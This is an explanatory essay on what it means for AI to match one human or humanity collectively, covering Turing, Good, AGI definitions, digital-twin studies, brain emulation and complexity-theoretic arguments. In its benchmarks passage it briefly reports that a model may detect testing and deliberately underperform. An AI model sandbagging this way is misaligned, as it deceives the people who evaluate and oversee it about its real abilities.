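# What it would take for an AI system to match one human, or humanity as a whole

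## Background: one human or all of humanity

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do the intellectual work humans do. The phrase covers two very different goals. One is a machine that can do what one person can do, and the other is a machine, or a great many machines, that can do what all people can do together. Researchers, companies and forecasters often use the phrase as though it meant a single level of ability.

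The *individual target* is an AI system that can do what one human being can do. The *collective target* is an AI system, or a population of them, that can do what humanity as a whole can do. A heart surgeon can repair a valve, but she probably cannot prove a new theorem in number theory, and she cannot interpret between forty languages. No one person can do all three, but humanity does them every day, in thousands of places at once, and also runs the hospitals, universities and conferences where the work happens. An AI system could therefore match the surgeon, or an ordinary adult with no special training, and still fall far short of humanity. A system that could do all three jobs would have a wider range of abilities than anyone who has ever lived, but it might still be unable to run a hospital.

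### Models, systems and copies

An AI *model* is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output, such as an answer or a label. Most current models learn from data through a training process that repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, to improve the outputs. An AI *system* is what people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. Other components can include standing instructions, a web search tool or a calculator. Engineers call the software that helps a model carry out particular tasks *scaffolding*. A system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, as well as answering questions, is an *agent*.

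The difference between a model and a system affects any comparison with people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They argue that developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and that a score for the model alone would tell little about how the product performs in use. They admit that the same model will seem more intelligent with better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. To address this, they suggest giving the human test-takers the same instructions and tools.

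A developer can run many copies of one model at once, and each running copy, or *instance*, can work on its own problem or talk to the others. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) gives an example from mathematics in which one instance generates several solutions to a problem, another checks each of them, and a third combines the results into a clear explanation. Agents that interact in this way form a *multi-agent system*, and they may cooperate or compete. There is therefore no natural way to count AIs as there is to count people, and a claim that an AI has matched a surgeon could refer to one instance or ten thousand.

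Researchers usually measure AI systems with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. People's results on the same test supply a *human baseline*. Benchmarks can mislead if a model met the questions during training, which is why Burnell and colleagues want private test sets. A model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls for more research on this problem. Even a score free of these problems may not show whom the model has equalled. On MMLU, a test spanning 57 academic subjects, the leading models of early 2025 scored about 90 per cent, which Aguirre describes as the level of an expert in each domain. He adds that no human could plausibly score so well in all the subjects, so the human standard on that test is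 in effect 57 different people.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a contested term for AI with roughly the range of human cognitive abilities. *Superintelligence* usually means AI far beyond the best humans in nearly all cognitive fields, though some authors require it to outdo all humans together.

### One man, any man, the human brain

The uncertainty about whom a machine should match is older than either term. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and tries to work out which is which. Turing then lets a machine take one player's part. When he restates the game later in the paper, the machine's opponent is "a man", whose schooling and talents he does not specify.

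Turing thought the typed format suited questions from almost any field of human endeavour, but the player only had to answer like one person with ordinary gaps in knowledge and skill. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and the player declines, saying it never could write poetry. Turing also wanted to separate physical from intellectual capacities, so his game would test a surgeon's account of an operation but not her skill with her hands. He made a modest forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

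Turing did compare one with many elsewhere, when he answered an objection from mathematical logic. For any particular machine of a certain kind, logicians can construct questions that it must answer wrongly or not at all. A person who sees a machine fail in this way may feel superior. Turing replied that the person has triumphed over only that one machine, not over all machines at once. He said that some people might be cleverer than a given machine, but other machines might be cleverer still.

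Fifteen years later, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". To show how far this human comparison is from the one in Turing's game, let *h(p, a)* be how well person *p* performs activity *a*, and *m(a)* how well the machine performs it.

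- An AI meets the individual target if there is some person *p* for whom *m(a)* ≥ *h(p, a)* in every activity that *p* can do.
- Good's machine must have *m(a)* far above *h(p, a)* for every person and every activity, which amounts to beating the best living specialist in each activity separately.
- For the collective target, let *H(a)* be the best that people can achieve at *a* when as many as necessary work on it together. The machine, or population of machines, needs *m(a)* ≥ *H(a)* for every *a*.

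*H(a)* is at least as high as the best individual score, because the group can always leave the job to its best member. For a large job such as designing an airliner, it is much higher, since nobody could finish alone. Good's wording refers to individuals, "however clever", so a machine could satisfy it and still fall short of what people do in groups.

The difference between surpassing any one person and surpassing humanity matters for the argument Good's paper is best known for. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. But teams design computers, and a machine that outdoes any one engineer does not automatically outdo the whole team. The conclusion therefore depends on how large a lead over any one person the word "far" requires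 in Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" came later. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on the danger of a new arms race. He defined it as systems that rival or surpass "the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The first criterion compares a system with a single brain, but the last covers the work of whole armies and industries. Gubrud's examples include piloting an aeroplane, managing a mine and planning a battle, which are jobs that different people do after different training.

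Gubrud pointed out that a manufacturer could copy a machine that matched one human brain without educating each copy for twenty years, and that "armies of them" could be networked to work on large problems. He concluded that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability. He expected real systems to take unfamiliar forms and bypass human equivalence altogether.

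Gubrud's usage did not spread, and the term became popular through a book title instead. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Its working title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001 and confirm that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel rejected "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term, partly because it implied that existing programs were weak and partly because philosophers already used it for a claim about machines having minds.

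According to the book's definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, an AGI has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems unknown to it when its makers built it. This definition describes flexibility without setting a level of ability or mentioning humans. Goertzel conceded that "general" was a problematic word, because no real intelligence is totally general, but he liked its echo of the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Because those tests rank individuals against one another, the name faintly suggested a single human mind, even though the definition did not.

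### From the human level to collective expertise

People have since come to conflate generality with level of ability. George Musser's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks many people who now speak of AGI really mean superintelligence. The two qualities are independent, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the earliest large language models, which learned to predict the next word of a text, were general even though they were barely articulate.

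Discussion notes from an online *Superintelligence Reading Group* give two possible meanings of "human-level" and a problem with each. If the term means at least as good as a human at every mental skill, the first machine to qualify will be far better than a human at many of them and will look "very super-human" on arrival. The term could also mean competitive with a human overall, strong in some skills and lacking others. The natural measure is then what an employer would pay, but a microscope might count as superhuman by that measure, since a company may well pay more for one than for a worker.

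Companies have favoured definitions that refer to humans in the plural. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition leaves unclear whether the humans are typical workers, the best workers in each trade, or the workforce acting together, and an AI could outperform these groups at very different times.

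Aguirre is more explicit than most about how many people an AI system is being compared with. He defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He observes that no single human has this kind of intelligence, though large collections of top experts would if they could be combined. He describes a superintelligent system as "outperforming collective human expertise". This definition compares the system with people collectively rather than with any individual, and it covers feats that no group of people could manage. Good's machine would meet Aguirre's standard for full AGI on intellectual work. Whether it would meet his standard for superintelligence depends on how much people gain by working together.

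### AI in late 2026

AI systems now outperform trained specialists at some demanding work but remain unreliable at other work. Casper and colleagues, writing in July 2026, report that models surpass PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of the biological and chemical knowledge relevant to weapons, and that new models have raised the number of security flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI. The same report describes doubts about the reliability and security of agents as a barrier to their adoption, and Burnell and colleagues warn that a system given the same complex task several times can give wildly different results. OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on 3 September 2026 and said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Researchers whom Musser interviewed were less sure. Joscha Bach of the California Institute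 for Machine Consciousness objected that a truly intelligent system would not need to absorb the entire internet, or to spend so much computing power on simple queries. His objection is more about how the systems learn and reason than about what they can produce. Goertzel compared Astra with one person, himself, in his own line of work. He found that he could do everything it did for him, only more slowly, and that it lacked a creative spark.

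### What a definition has to settle

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when it will arrive to differing definitions. These concepts differ in a few choices that every author makes, knowingly or not.

Comparing an AI system with humans involves several choices. The first is what counts as a match. An AI interpreter might only need to translate as well as a professional, by any method, or it might also need to hesitate and make mistakes where a professional would. The second is which human sets the standard, since the median adult, a working surgeon and the best surgeon alive differ greatly in ability. The third is whether the comparison covers one profession, all the professions a single person could learn, or every profession there is. The fourth is the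 length of the task. A test question takes a minute, whereas a surgeon needs years to acquire her skill and a mathematician may spend a decade on one proof, and success at the short task is weak evidence of success at the long one. The last is how many people the system must match. A comparison with one person covers a single mind and its working day, while a comparison with all eight billion also covers the division of labour, the institutions that organise it, and everything that people accomplish only because others are doing something else.

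## What counts as reproducing a human ability

A machine could match a human interpreter in three senses. It *matches results* if its translations are as good as hers, however it produces them. It *matches behaviour* if it responds as she would, including her hesitations, slips and gaps in vocabulary. It *matches mechanism* if it reproduces the process in her brain that produces the translations.

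An AI that perfectly copied the process a human interpreter uses to translate would behave as she does, and an AI that always behaved as she does would translate as well as she does. Neither inference works in reverse. Translation software can produce good text without hesitating as an interpreter would, and a recording of her voice can reproduce what she said one afternoon without translating anything. People who talk about human-level AI mostly mean matching a human's results. *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, defines it as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do. The page adds that people don't usually require the AI to be indistinguishable from a human, and that a common requirement is that it have a human's economically valuable skills.

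### A sum, a haircut, a waiter and a microscope

In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a company inviting the public to try its new AI, which fails when a visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913. The company replies that it promised human-level AI, and that most people cannot do the multiplication either. If the promise was to match human behaviour, this is a fair defence. A machine that answered 289,421 at once would be easy to tell from a person, and in one of Turing's own sample exchanges the hidden player spends about thirty seconds on an addition and gets it wrong. If the promise was to match human results, the defence depends on what tools the person may use. Most adults can find the product with pencil and paper, so a machine that cannot find it at all matches only a person who has to work it out mentally. If the promise was to match the mechanism of human thought, the failure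 is not evidence either way, because many different processes are bad at long multiplication.

Yampolskiy uses the story to separate human-level AI from AGI, which he defines as an agent that can learn anything any other agent can learn. People do not meet that definition. He thinks, for example, that no unaided human could learn to estimate a face from DNA or to tell from an image of the retina whether someone smokes, and narrow AI systems could already attempt both in 2020. A machine can match a human in all three senses without being able to do either task.

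AI Impacts offers a case that is harder to judge by results. Suppose AI replaces every hairdresser, and its haircuts are slightly worse in some respects but very cheap. If slightly worse is not good enough to count as human-level, machines could take over a whole trade without being human-level at it. If it is good enough, someone has to decide how much worse is too much. Letting customers decide does not help, because buyers already prefer the output of many machines to anything a person could make, and nobody calls those machines human-level. The simplest answer is to separate whether AI has replaced hairdressers, which it has, from whether it cuts hair as well as they did, which it does not.

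Market value is a poor guide to whether a machine matches a human. In an example from the reading group's notes, a laboratory may pay more for a microscope than for an assistant. The microscope does one thing that no eye can do, but none of the assistant's other work. AI Impacts objects that a machine equal in value to a human need not have any of the traits that make the subject interesting, such as agency, superior cognitive abilities or a tendency to put people out of work.

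A few customers prefer a human waiter, so AI might never compete for the whole of a waiter's job. AI Impacts thinks this would matter little, and that a definition requiring AI to replace people in every economically useful skill therefore sets the bar too high. These customers want the waiter to be human, which is not an ability. A machine that served the same meal with perfect manners would still disappoint them once they knew what it was, and so would a robot with a copy of a waiter's brain.

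The surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts cites exclude this case. Their questions are about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, leaving aside tasks such as jury service where being human is an advantage. The hairdressing machine does not meet this definition because it does not do the job better than human hairdressers.

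### Cost, and why the first match would look superhuman

AI Impacts distinguishes human-level AI *at any cost* from human-level AI *at human cost*, which is as cheap as a person and usable in the same situations. An AI that did one person's work for ten billion dollars a year would be only the first kind, because it would match the person's results at a price no employer would want to pay. The first kind matters for how the public would react and whether such a system might acquire resources illicitly or cause destruction. The second matters for wages, economic growth and whether AI developers could use AI labour to speed up their own work. HLMI is the second kind because its definition includes "more cheaply".

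The time between the two could be short. AI Impacts, which last revised its page in 2022, observed that few AI applications then cost more than ten times as much to run as a human. But some did, and an early human-level system might also be very slow, so AI Impacts draws no firm conclusion about the delay.

A machine at least as good as a human at *every* skill would look superhuman from the start, as the reading group's notes observed, because machines acquire skills unevenly. They passed people at arithmetic generations ago and at chess in the 1990s, and they kept improving at both. In the notation used earlier, a machine meets the standard only when *m(a)* ≥ *h(p, a)* holds for every activity *a*, so the date depends on the last activity to reach the human level. By then, the machine will have met or exceeded that level in most other activities for years, in some by enormous margins. AI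 Impacts warns that what people predict about human-level AI, such as its effect on jobs, may therefore come true before any machine technically qualifies.

This argument applies to matching human results. To match human behaviour, a machine would have to hide the abilities it has beyond a human's, as it would to succeed in Turing's imitation game.

### Simulating particular people

Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether language models can match the behaviour of particular people. In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that receives information about one person and answers new questions as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study. An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 American adults for two hours each, and they also completed surveys and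 behavioural experiments. The researchers then gave a language model each person's transcript, about 6,500 words long, and asked it to predict answers it had not seen, including those to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, stresses that the 85 per cent result widely reported in 2024 is a normalised figure. People do not answer a survey identically twice, so Park and colleagues divided the model's accuracy by the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Their revised version of November 2026 gives the raw figures, and the right-hand column below divides these by the participants' own accuracy of 79.5 per cent.

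| What the model had to work with | Agreement with the person's answers | Share of the person's agreement with herself |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic attributes only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Further training on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% |

A model that knew only demographic attributes reached 76 per cent on the normalised scale. Much of the original headline figure therefore reflects how people with similar demographics tend to answer, and the interview added about eleven points. Interviews and surveys also improved predictions of personality traits, but not of what people did in economic games played for real money. The simulated people played those games more rationally than the real ones, and none of the methods reduced this difference.

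A second project, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), published a dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who answered over 500 questions in four rounds. Digital twins built from most of each participant's answers predicted the rest, which came from experiments on biases in judgement. Their predictions were 72 per cent accurate, which is 88 per cent of the rate at which participants gave the same answers when asked again. The experiments were well known, however, so the underlying model's training data might have included descriptions of them.

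To rule this out, Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025). They scored each answer by how close it was to the person's own. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, an answer of 6 scored 0.833 if the person had answered 5. The full twins, which were given five hundred of the person's answers about their life and opinions, averaged 0.748. Twins given only demographic information averaged 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The bare model, given no information about the person, averaged 0.734, which is 0.014 below the full twins.

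Peng and colleagues also measured whether the twins captured differences between people. For each question, they correlated the twins' answers with the humans' answers across participants. The average correlation was 0.20, against 0.145 with demographics alone. Twins can be equally accurate and still differ on this measure. Suppose two people of similar background rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins that answer 3 and 3 miss by one point each, and so do twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. Park and colleagues had reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A twin can do well on that version merely by giving the popular answer to each question. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) computes both versions for six models on the Twin-2K-500 participants.

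Some of the errors Peng and colleagues found occur because the twins are too capable. When a question had a correct answer, the twins tended to know it even though their human counterparts often did not. The twins also did not show several common human biases. In a new experiment they did not favour the preselected option as people do, but in a classic version of the same experiment they favoured it strongly, probably because the published result was in the training data. Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, and switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not help. Stronger models have appeared since, but they may not make better twins, because one of the faults is knowing more than the person.

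Even the good scores cover only a small part of a person's behaviour. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that no set of inputs captures a whole person, so every twin leaves something out by design. *Identity from the Outside* adds that questionnaire answers don't show whether a twin could pass for someone in conversation, in front of people who know her well, or over a long period. So matching the behaviour of one ordinary adult is still an unsolved problem, even though AI systems outperform specialists on some expert tests.

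### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in a 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that language models trained on human text could become more capable than a perfect imitation of the people who wrote it. During training, a model sees the beginning of a text and has to assign probabilities to what comes next, which can be harder than writing the text.

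One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The writer picks the primes, say 97 and 103, multiplies them and writes 9,991 first. A model reading from left to right sees 9,991 and has to find the factors. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but no publicly known method can factor the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The results section of a scientific paper is similar. The researchers ran the experiment and wrote down what happened, while a model that predicts the numbers has to work out how the experiment would go.

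Yudkowsky's point is about how hard the task is, and it does not show that any model performs it well. A model that cannot factor the number will spread its probabilities over many possible digits and score poorly on that line. Still, his point implies that training on human text does not by itself limit a model to the ability of the people who wrote it. A model that became very good at prediction would have to exceed them in some respects, and would then need a further restraint to behave like any one of them.

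### Emulating a brain

The most literal way to match a human is to copy her brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe *brain emulation* as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Their definition marks the difference between behaviour and mechanism precisely. Let *x(t)* be the state of the brain at time *t* and *I* its input. The state changes by a rule *f*, and another rule *g* turns it into output:

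*x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))* and *O(t) = g(x(t))*

A model with its own state *X(t)* and its own rules *F* and *G* is a *simulation* of the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an *emulation* if *F* is also the same rule as the brain's rule *f*, once each state of the model has been paired with a state of the brain. A digital twin is meant only to be a simulation. Even simulation, taken strictly, may be impossible for a brain, because networks of as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until the model and the brain diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the random noise in the brain.

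They list nine success criteria in rough order of difficulty.

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of every kind of object in the brain at a chosen scale, with its properties and interactions |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of a whole brain |
| 2. Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that each object in the brain has an entry |
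| 3. Functional brain emulation | A running model that shows basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4. Species generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5. Individual brain emulation | Activity more like that of the original brain than of any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role, such as doing every task in a job |
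| 6b. Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c. Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

A human emulation at level 4 would already meet the target of matching one human, since it could learn and do what some human can. Level 5 would preserve the skill of a particular surgeon. At level 6a, the standard is again results and behaviour, and in the extreme case people who knew the original person could not tell her answers from the emulation's. Sandberg and Bostrom set level 6 aside because it raises unsettled questions about consciousness and identity.

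The central hypothesis of *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* is that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. They would need to know what the parts are, how they are connected and how each one responds to its neighbours. Running the model would then reproduce the intelligence. This requires a scale below which the details stop mattering. Computers have one, since software can reproduce an old games console bit by bit without modelling the currents in its circuits. If the brain is instead like turbulent water, which has no such scale, emulation is infeasible. Most participants at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap expected that a model at a level of detail between the firing of neurons and the chemistry inside them would suffice. They thought it would require scanning at a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Estimates of the computing power needed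 also depend on the scale chosen.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who attended the workshop, later denied that the document was a roadmap. In the MIRI interview *Randal A Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he objects that the original white paper dealt almost entirely with scanning structure. It did not explain how to use the inputs and outputs of an unknown piece of tissue to work out what it computes, a problem engineers call *system identification*. He argues that without a solution, nobody can say which details matter or what would count as a satisfactory emulation.

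Progress since then has been greatest at the lower levels and in small brains. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly's wiring to build a computer simulation, which correctly predicted which neurons respond to certain tastes and help start feeding. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with roughly 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. Its researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons in the living mouse, which supplies some of the evidence about function that Koene found missing.

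### The look-up table

If emulation is so far off, it matters whether a machine could match a human without it. The philosopher Ned Block gave a famous reason for doubt in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Only finitely many typed conversations could fit into an hour, so a team of programmers could in principle pick out all those in which one party's replies are sensible and store them in a machine. Each time the interrogator types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next reply. It would pass an hour of Turing's test just by looking things up. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

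The argument resumed in 2026, when four researchers claimed in *Nature* that current AI systems have general intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin wrote in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a large enough look-up table could handle any task done through a keyboard, and that only its programmers would be intelligent. He thinks people are entitled to infer each other's intelligence from behaviour because they know that other people have similar brains and are not cheating. He compares this with judging at a glance that an apple in a shop grew on a tree, which is reasonable until one learns that somebody has been making convincing imitations.

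An old reply is that the table could not exist. A 100-character message using 26 letters and a space can take 27¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10¹⁴³, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin answers that the table's size does not matter because the table is a conceptual example. He argues that if an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour in principle, intelligence cannot consist in that behaviour.

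Block is right about the concept of intelligence, but a claim about ability does not need that concept. If a machine translates whatever it is given as well as an interpreter does, her employer can rely on its translations whether it reasons, looks them up or works in some other way. The individual target compares *m(a)* with *h(p, a)*, and neither quantity is defined in terms of a process. On this reading, Block's machine, if it existed, would match a human at an hour of typed conversation without being intelligent.

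How a machine works still matters as evidence of its abilities. Testers cannot try every input, so any claim about ability extends from the cases they tried to cases they did not, and how far it extends depends on how the machine works. Peng and colleagues' twins showed the preference for preselected options in the published experiment but not in the new one, as a system would if it had partly memorised the answer. Nobody can build a lookup table that covers all conversations, so a real machine that does well on new questions must be computing its answers somehow.

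### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that no machine will get that far by learning from data. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so that a program with human-like behaviour exists in principle. Their claim is that finding it is *intractable*. In computer science a problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as *n*² or *n*³. An intractable problem may be solvable for small inputs, but the time needed for larger ones soon becomes astronomical.

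The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including methods not yet invented. She draws samples from a distribution *D*, each consisting of a situation *s* and something a human might do in it, *b*. The situations are strings of up to *n* binary digits. For each situation, *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of human-like behaviours and *B* the set of all possible behaviours. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

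Pr[*A(s)* ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + *ε(n)*

The fraction on the right is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and *ε(n)* is a margin that may shrink as *n* grows, though no faster than one over some power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia only has to do slightly better than guessing. She may also fail most of the time, as long as her probability of success, *δ(n)*, stays within the same limit on how fast it shrinks. The paper calls this problem AI-by-Learning. *D* may describe one individual or a finite group of people, so the result, if correct, would apply to both.

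The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the data are strings of *n* binary digits, each string labelled 0 or 1. The task is to tell whether an efficient program of length at most *k* predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does appreciably better than a coin toss, given a guarantee that one of the two is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable. The rest of the proof is by contradiction.

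1. Suppose that some method *M* solves AI-by-Learning in a tractable amount of time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and feed its data to *M* as though they recorded human behaviour. The strings play the part of situations, the labels play the part of behaviours, and *K* is set to *k*. Guessing would be right half the time.
3. *M* returns a program. Test it on fresh samples and count its correct answers.
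4. Because *M* may fail on any one attempt, repeat the procedure many times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, then a perfect program must exist, since in the other case nothing could beat it clearly. If the best program does not, the labels are almost certainly unpredictable, because *M* would otherwise have found something.
6. All of this takes a tractable amount of time, so *M* would solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Hirahara showed that nothing can, and therefore *M* does not exist.

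Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the near future is a "decoy" that looks human in casual tests but departs from human behaviour in exponentially many situations. They extend this conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning, arguing that these too must handle an unlimited range of situations.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof's mistake is to change what *D* means. At the start *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in step 2 it becomes any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including the artificial puzzles of Perfect-vs-Chance. A method that learns from human data can fail on those puzzles without producing a contradiction. Assuming in step 1 that *M* works on every such distribution would save the proof, but it would then show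 only that no method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy supports the objection with a parody. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to humans, so one could replace human behaviour with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and prove that no machine can learn to classify them, although neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The same proof would rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Human behaviour, like photographs, has a lot of structure that a learning method can exploit. For example, someone playing chess almost always makes legal moves. Networks designed for images learn the patterns in them well because their design already favours those patterns, and a design that suits human behaviour equally well might exist.

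A defender of the proof could look for some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can follow complicated procedures with pencil and paper, such as encrypting a message, and nobody could learn to predict the encrypted text without the key. Guerzhoy replies that the difficulty comes from hiding the key and the intermediate steps. If the data included every step, the procedure might be easy to learn. Yudkowsky's list of primes is similarly hard to predict because the writer has left out what she knew. Other humans cannot predict the list either, so failing to predict it would be a strange reason to deny that a machine behaves like a human.

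The objection defeats the proof as it stands. As Guerzhoy acknowledges, it does not show that learning human behaviour is tractable. The experiments with twins cannot show this either. The twins did beat random answers, but the theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, and a set of questionnaires has one fixed size. The theorem is also about matching human behaviour, whatever process produces it. A machine that responded as no human would, for instance because its answers were better, would not solve AI-by-Learning, but it could still match a human's results.

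*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) gives a broader argument against proofs of this type. These proofs rest on the widely believed but unproved assumption that certain problems have no fast solution. A physical process on Earth produced humans. If producing a creature with human-level language were intractable for any physical process, then either that assumption is false or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. This argument counts against van Rooij and colleagues' broadest claim, that creating human-level cognition is inherently intractable. It has less force against their formal problem, because evolution did not produce humans by studying samples of human behaviour.

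## Which human sets the standard

Even if a machine can use any method to match human results, the standard depends on whose results it has to match. Under the formula given earlier for the individual target, the machine must equal *some* person *p* in everything *p* can do. Taken literally, this is far too easy, because almost any program would qualify. *The range of human intelligence*, from AI Impacts, points out that some comatose people fail at almost any cognitive task. The target should therefore specify a group of people and a place within that group, and this choice can change whether the same machine meets it.

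Suppose a program translates between Portuguese and English better than 30 per cent of the people who are fluent in both. Suppose also that 1 per cent of all people and 2 per cent of adults who finished secondary school are fluent in both, and that nobody else can translate between them. If a share *s* of a group has a skill, and the program beats a share *q* of those who have it, then the program beats 1 − *s*(1 − *q*) of the whole group, because it also beats everyone without the skill. The figure below for professional interpreters is also assumed.

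| Comparison group | Share of the group the program beats |
|---|---|
| All living people | 99.3% |
| Adults with a secondary education | 98.6% |
| Adults fluent in both languages | 30% |
| Professional interpreters | 2% |
| The best interpreter alive | None |

The developer could truthfully advertise the top line. A hospital that needs an interpreter would care about the fourth.

Published comparisons mix these groups. The newsletter One Useful Thing collected early results, from the time of OpenAI's GPT-4, in which AI did better than people at work that seems to need empathy and judgement. AI beat an average person in a debating experiment. GPT-4 did better than 85 per cent of people at helping someone rethink a distressing situation, and its ideas for new companies beat those of business school students. The only people tested on the job they did for a living were 20 primary care doctors,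 and a Google medical model beat them on 28 of 32 measures in consultations by text message.

### Skilled adults or educated adults

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023, last revised September 2025) includes the comparison group in its definition. It ranks systems by *percentile*, the percentage of a group that a system equals or beats. For every level above the lowest, the group includes only adults who have the relevant skill. For example, it would compare a system's written English only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

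| Level | Standard | Example in one narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue at chess |
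| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold at predicting protein shapes |

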